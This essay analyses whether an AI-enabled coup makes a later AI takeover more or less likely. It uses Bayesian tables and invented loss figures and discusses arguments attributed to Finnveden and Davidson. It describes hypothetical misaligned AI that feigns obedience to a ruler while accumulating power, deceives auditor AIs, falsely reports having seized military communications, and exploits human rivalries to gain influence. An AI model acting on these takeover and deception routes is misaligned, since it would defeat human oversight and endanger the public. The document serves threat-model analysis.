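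An honest company can ask for help when its AI misbehaves, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a chief executive has sent drones to surround the legislature, and they stop obeying him. The army, the police and rival AI companies are best placed to stop the drones, but he would have to confess to a coup to get their help. He may wait, hoping that the problem will go away, until it is too late for them to intervene.

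The outcome depends on the kind of flaw. An AI that cheats to get good scores might convincingly report that it had taken over the army's communications when it hadn't, and the coup would then probably fail. A coup is more likely to turn into an AI takeover if the AI wants power for its own purposes and can keep it.

Some plotters could still keep people in control. A popular president might find thousands of supporters willing to watch over his AI, and officers who lead a coup usually bring soldiers with them. A chief executive with three confidants has too few people for this, so Finnveden's argument, like the argument about secrecy, is strongest when the group is small.

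A misaligned AI might also struggle to control everything the plotters give it. Davidson told AXRP that he expects hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general-purpose model, to run drones and robots directly. He thinks it might be very hard to make all of them obey the same few people while military contractors review the designs and the army looks for foreign tampering. He gives this as a reason why a corporate coup might fail, but an AI trying to take power for itself would have the same difficulty. Plotters who help their AI get hidden controls past those reviewers remove this obstacle for the AI as well as for themselves.

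### What it proves if the AI hands over power

If an AI capable of taking over a country does so on a plotter's orders and then gives the plotter control, Finnveden thinks this would be good evidence that alignment was working. He therefore expects the remaining risk of an AI takeover to be much lower after a successful coup than before it.

Someone in the same discussion replied that the evidence is not that strong. If a misaligned AI found people useful for taking over the United States, it might still find them useful afterwards. It could serve the new ruler while gathering more power, then turn on him later.

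Bayes' rule shows what they disagree about. Let m be the chance before the seizure that the AI is misaligned, h the chance that an aligned AI hands over power, and k the chance that a misaligned one does. After a handover, the chance that the AI is misaligned is

m × k / (m × k + (1 − m) × h)

If m is 30% and h is 95%, the answer depends on k. Both figures are invented, and h is below 100% because even an aligned AI might bungle the operation.

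| Chance that a misaligned AI hands over power (k) | Chance that the AI is misaligned, given a handover | Chance at the outset that a misaligned AI withholds power | Chance at the outset that a misaligned AI hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% | 12% | 21% | 9% |
| 60% | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| 90% | 29% | 3% | 27% |

If k is 30%, a handover reduces the chance of misalignment from 30% to about 12%, which supports Finnveden. If k is 90%, the chance falls only to about 29%, so the plotter learns almost nothing.

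Finnveden partly accepted the reply, but thought it raised a question of definition. Suppose the AI is almost certain to gain control eventually, and keeps a human leader who thinks he is in charge, only because having one is convenient in international politics. If this counts as an AI takeover, his claim that AI takeover becomes much less likely after a human takeover still holds. If it counts as a human takeover, an AI takeover would probably follow. He added that the practical result is the same under either definition. In the table, the last two columns always add up to 30%, because k affects only the point at which a misaligned AI reveals itself.

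The value of k probably depends on how much the AI still needs people. The AI would have good reason to hand over power while people still ran the power stations and chip factories, or while foreign governments preferred to deal with a human leader. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Chinese diplomats negotiate with the chief executive before they hold a ceremonial meeting with the US president, so a human figurehead could be useful even to a very capable AI. A k of 90% therefore seems at least as plausible as 30% for the first months after a coup.

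Obedience becomes better evidence of alignment once the AI no longer needs the ruler. Suppose k is 90%, and that from then on a misaligned AI would have a 50% chance each year of turning on him. After two years of obedience, the chance that the AI was misaligned would fall from 29% to about 9%. But the ruler would have to spend those two years at the AI's mercy, and he might not know when it had stopped needing him.

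The person who replied to Finnveden also saw evidence for the opposite conclusion, since a successful coup suggests that people neglected basic alignment work too. If somebody can take over the United States with AI, the world has failed to take practical precautions against something almost nobody wants. Some of those precautions, such as alignment audits and better security, would also have made an AI takeover less likely.

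If that raised an observer's estimate of m from 30% to 50%, the chance of misalignment after a handover would be about 24% with k at 30%, and about 49% with k at 90%. In the second case, the observer should be more worried about the AI after the coup than before it. The plotter would learn much less, since he already knew how little anyone had checked his AI.

### What happens to the race

Finnveden's second reason why the remaining risk might fall is that a coup ends the race to build AI within that country. With no domestic rivals, the ruler could take longer to test each new system.

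But he would also lose the rivals who might have checked his AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executives of other companies demand that their AIs audit his, and the government agrees, but his AI is already capable enough to fool theirs. By then the government has in effect shut down the other American projects and given their computing power to his company, so nobody in the country can build a stronger auditor. Fear of falling behind China also makes it unthinkable to go without the most powerful AI.

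A participant in the discussion replied that reckless competition between countries would probably continue, and doubted that many people would seize power to stop a race. Finnveden answered that AI would have to be very capable before such a coup was possible. A country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon after the coup, and a leader willing to seize power at home would probably be willing to end the race too. Finnveden conceded that this argument fails if the race is very close.

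Even with a big lead, the ruler would probably have to depend on the same AI again, against foreign governments with their own armies and AI. He would give it wider powers before he had much evidence that it was loyal. Davidson also suggested on AXRP that a country might become more warlike after an AI-enabled coup. In the United States today, many groups share power, some of them want good relations with allies, and competition between companies keeps AI prices down for foreigners. A dictator could ignore all of this, and foreign governments that feared him would have more reason to rush the development of their own AI.

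A seizure of power therefore lowers later risk most clearly if the country already has a large lead and the ruler uses the extra time to look for flaws in the AI. If either condition fails, he may have removed his domestic critics without slowing rivals abroad.

### Does preventing power grabs also reduce misalignment risk?

The exchange began when a commenter questioned whether preventing AI-enabled coups was worthwhile. The commenter supposed that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover only 10% of it. A human takeover that prevented an AI takeover would then be worth having whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10%. The commenter added that this assumes the two risks are uncorrelated.

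Finnveden rejected that assumption because a plotter ends up ruling mainly if the plotter's AI is aligned, and in that case an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Most successful human takeovers would therefore happen where otherwise nobody would have taken over.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 and a human takeover as a loss of 10. There is a 30% chance that the leading AI is misaligned, and without a coup, people would find and fix the problem in 40% of those cases. The chance of an AI takeover without a coup is then 18%, so the expected loss is 18. On the commenter's reasoning, a coup would replace this with a loss of 10.

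But if a plotter seizes power with the same AI and nobody checks it, a misaligned system eventually takes control 30% of the time, and he rules the other 70%. The expected loss is 30 + 7 = 37, about twice as much as without the coup. The coup would be better only if he later found and repaired a misaligned AI more than about 70% of the time. In this example, an open society does so only 40% of the time, and a dictator would probably have fewer people willing to tell him about a fault.

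The commenter's argument also fails if a human takeover would be much worse than a loss of 10. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he called a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He argued that people who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and may be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI that no longer accepted human control could still keep some of the decent values from its training. But he acknowledged that future AI may get much more training in completing tasks than in being kind, in which case it might use its power for something almost worthless to people. On his view, a misaligned AI that betrayed a dictator might be an improvement, so the case for preventing coups would depend less on misalignment.

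Finnveden thinks that anyone who considers human takeover much less bad than AI takeover has to examine each measure against human takeover separately, because some could make AI takeover more likely. If governments demanded many more alignment audits because they feared coups, for example, both risks would fall. Security that stops insiders from secretly altering a model should also reduce both, since it makes it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its aims on to its successors. Another participant in the discussion pointed out a misaligned AI might gain influence by helping ambitious people seize power, much as the Spanish conquistadors exploited rivalries among the peoples they conquered. If ambitious people have fewer ways to seize power, the AI has less to offer them.

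A single national AI project could reduce misalignment by ending the race between companies, but it would put the most powerful AI under a few people's control. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed project could still make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little currently constrains companies or the government. He thinks several regulated projects would probably be safer still. Leaders could use the fear of coups as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies, which would remove independent reviewers and make both coups and misalignment more likely.

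Reducing the risk from misaligned AI may be a modest benefit of preventing coups, compared with preventing the coups themselves. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and gave a similar figure for AI takeover, though he called the coup estimate "very made up". If 12% to 29% of successful coups left the ruler depending on misaligned AI, as in the invented example above, preventing all of them would lower the chance of that outcome by about 1 to 3 percentage points. It would also prevent the attempts in which the AI kept power from the start. But some of the same systems would have been misaligned without any coup, and other people might also have missed the misalignment.
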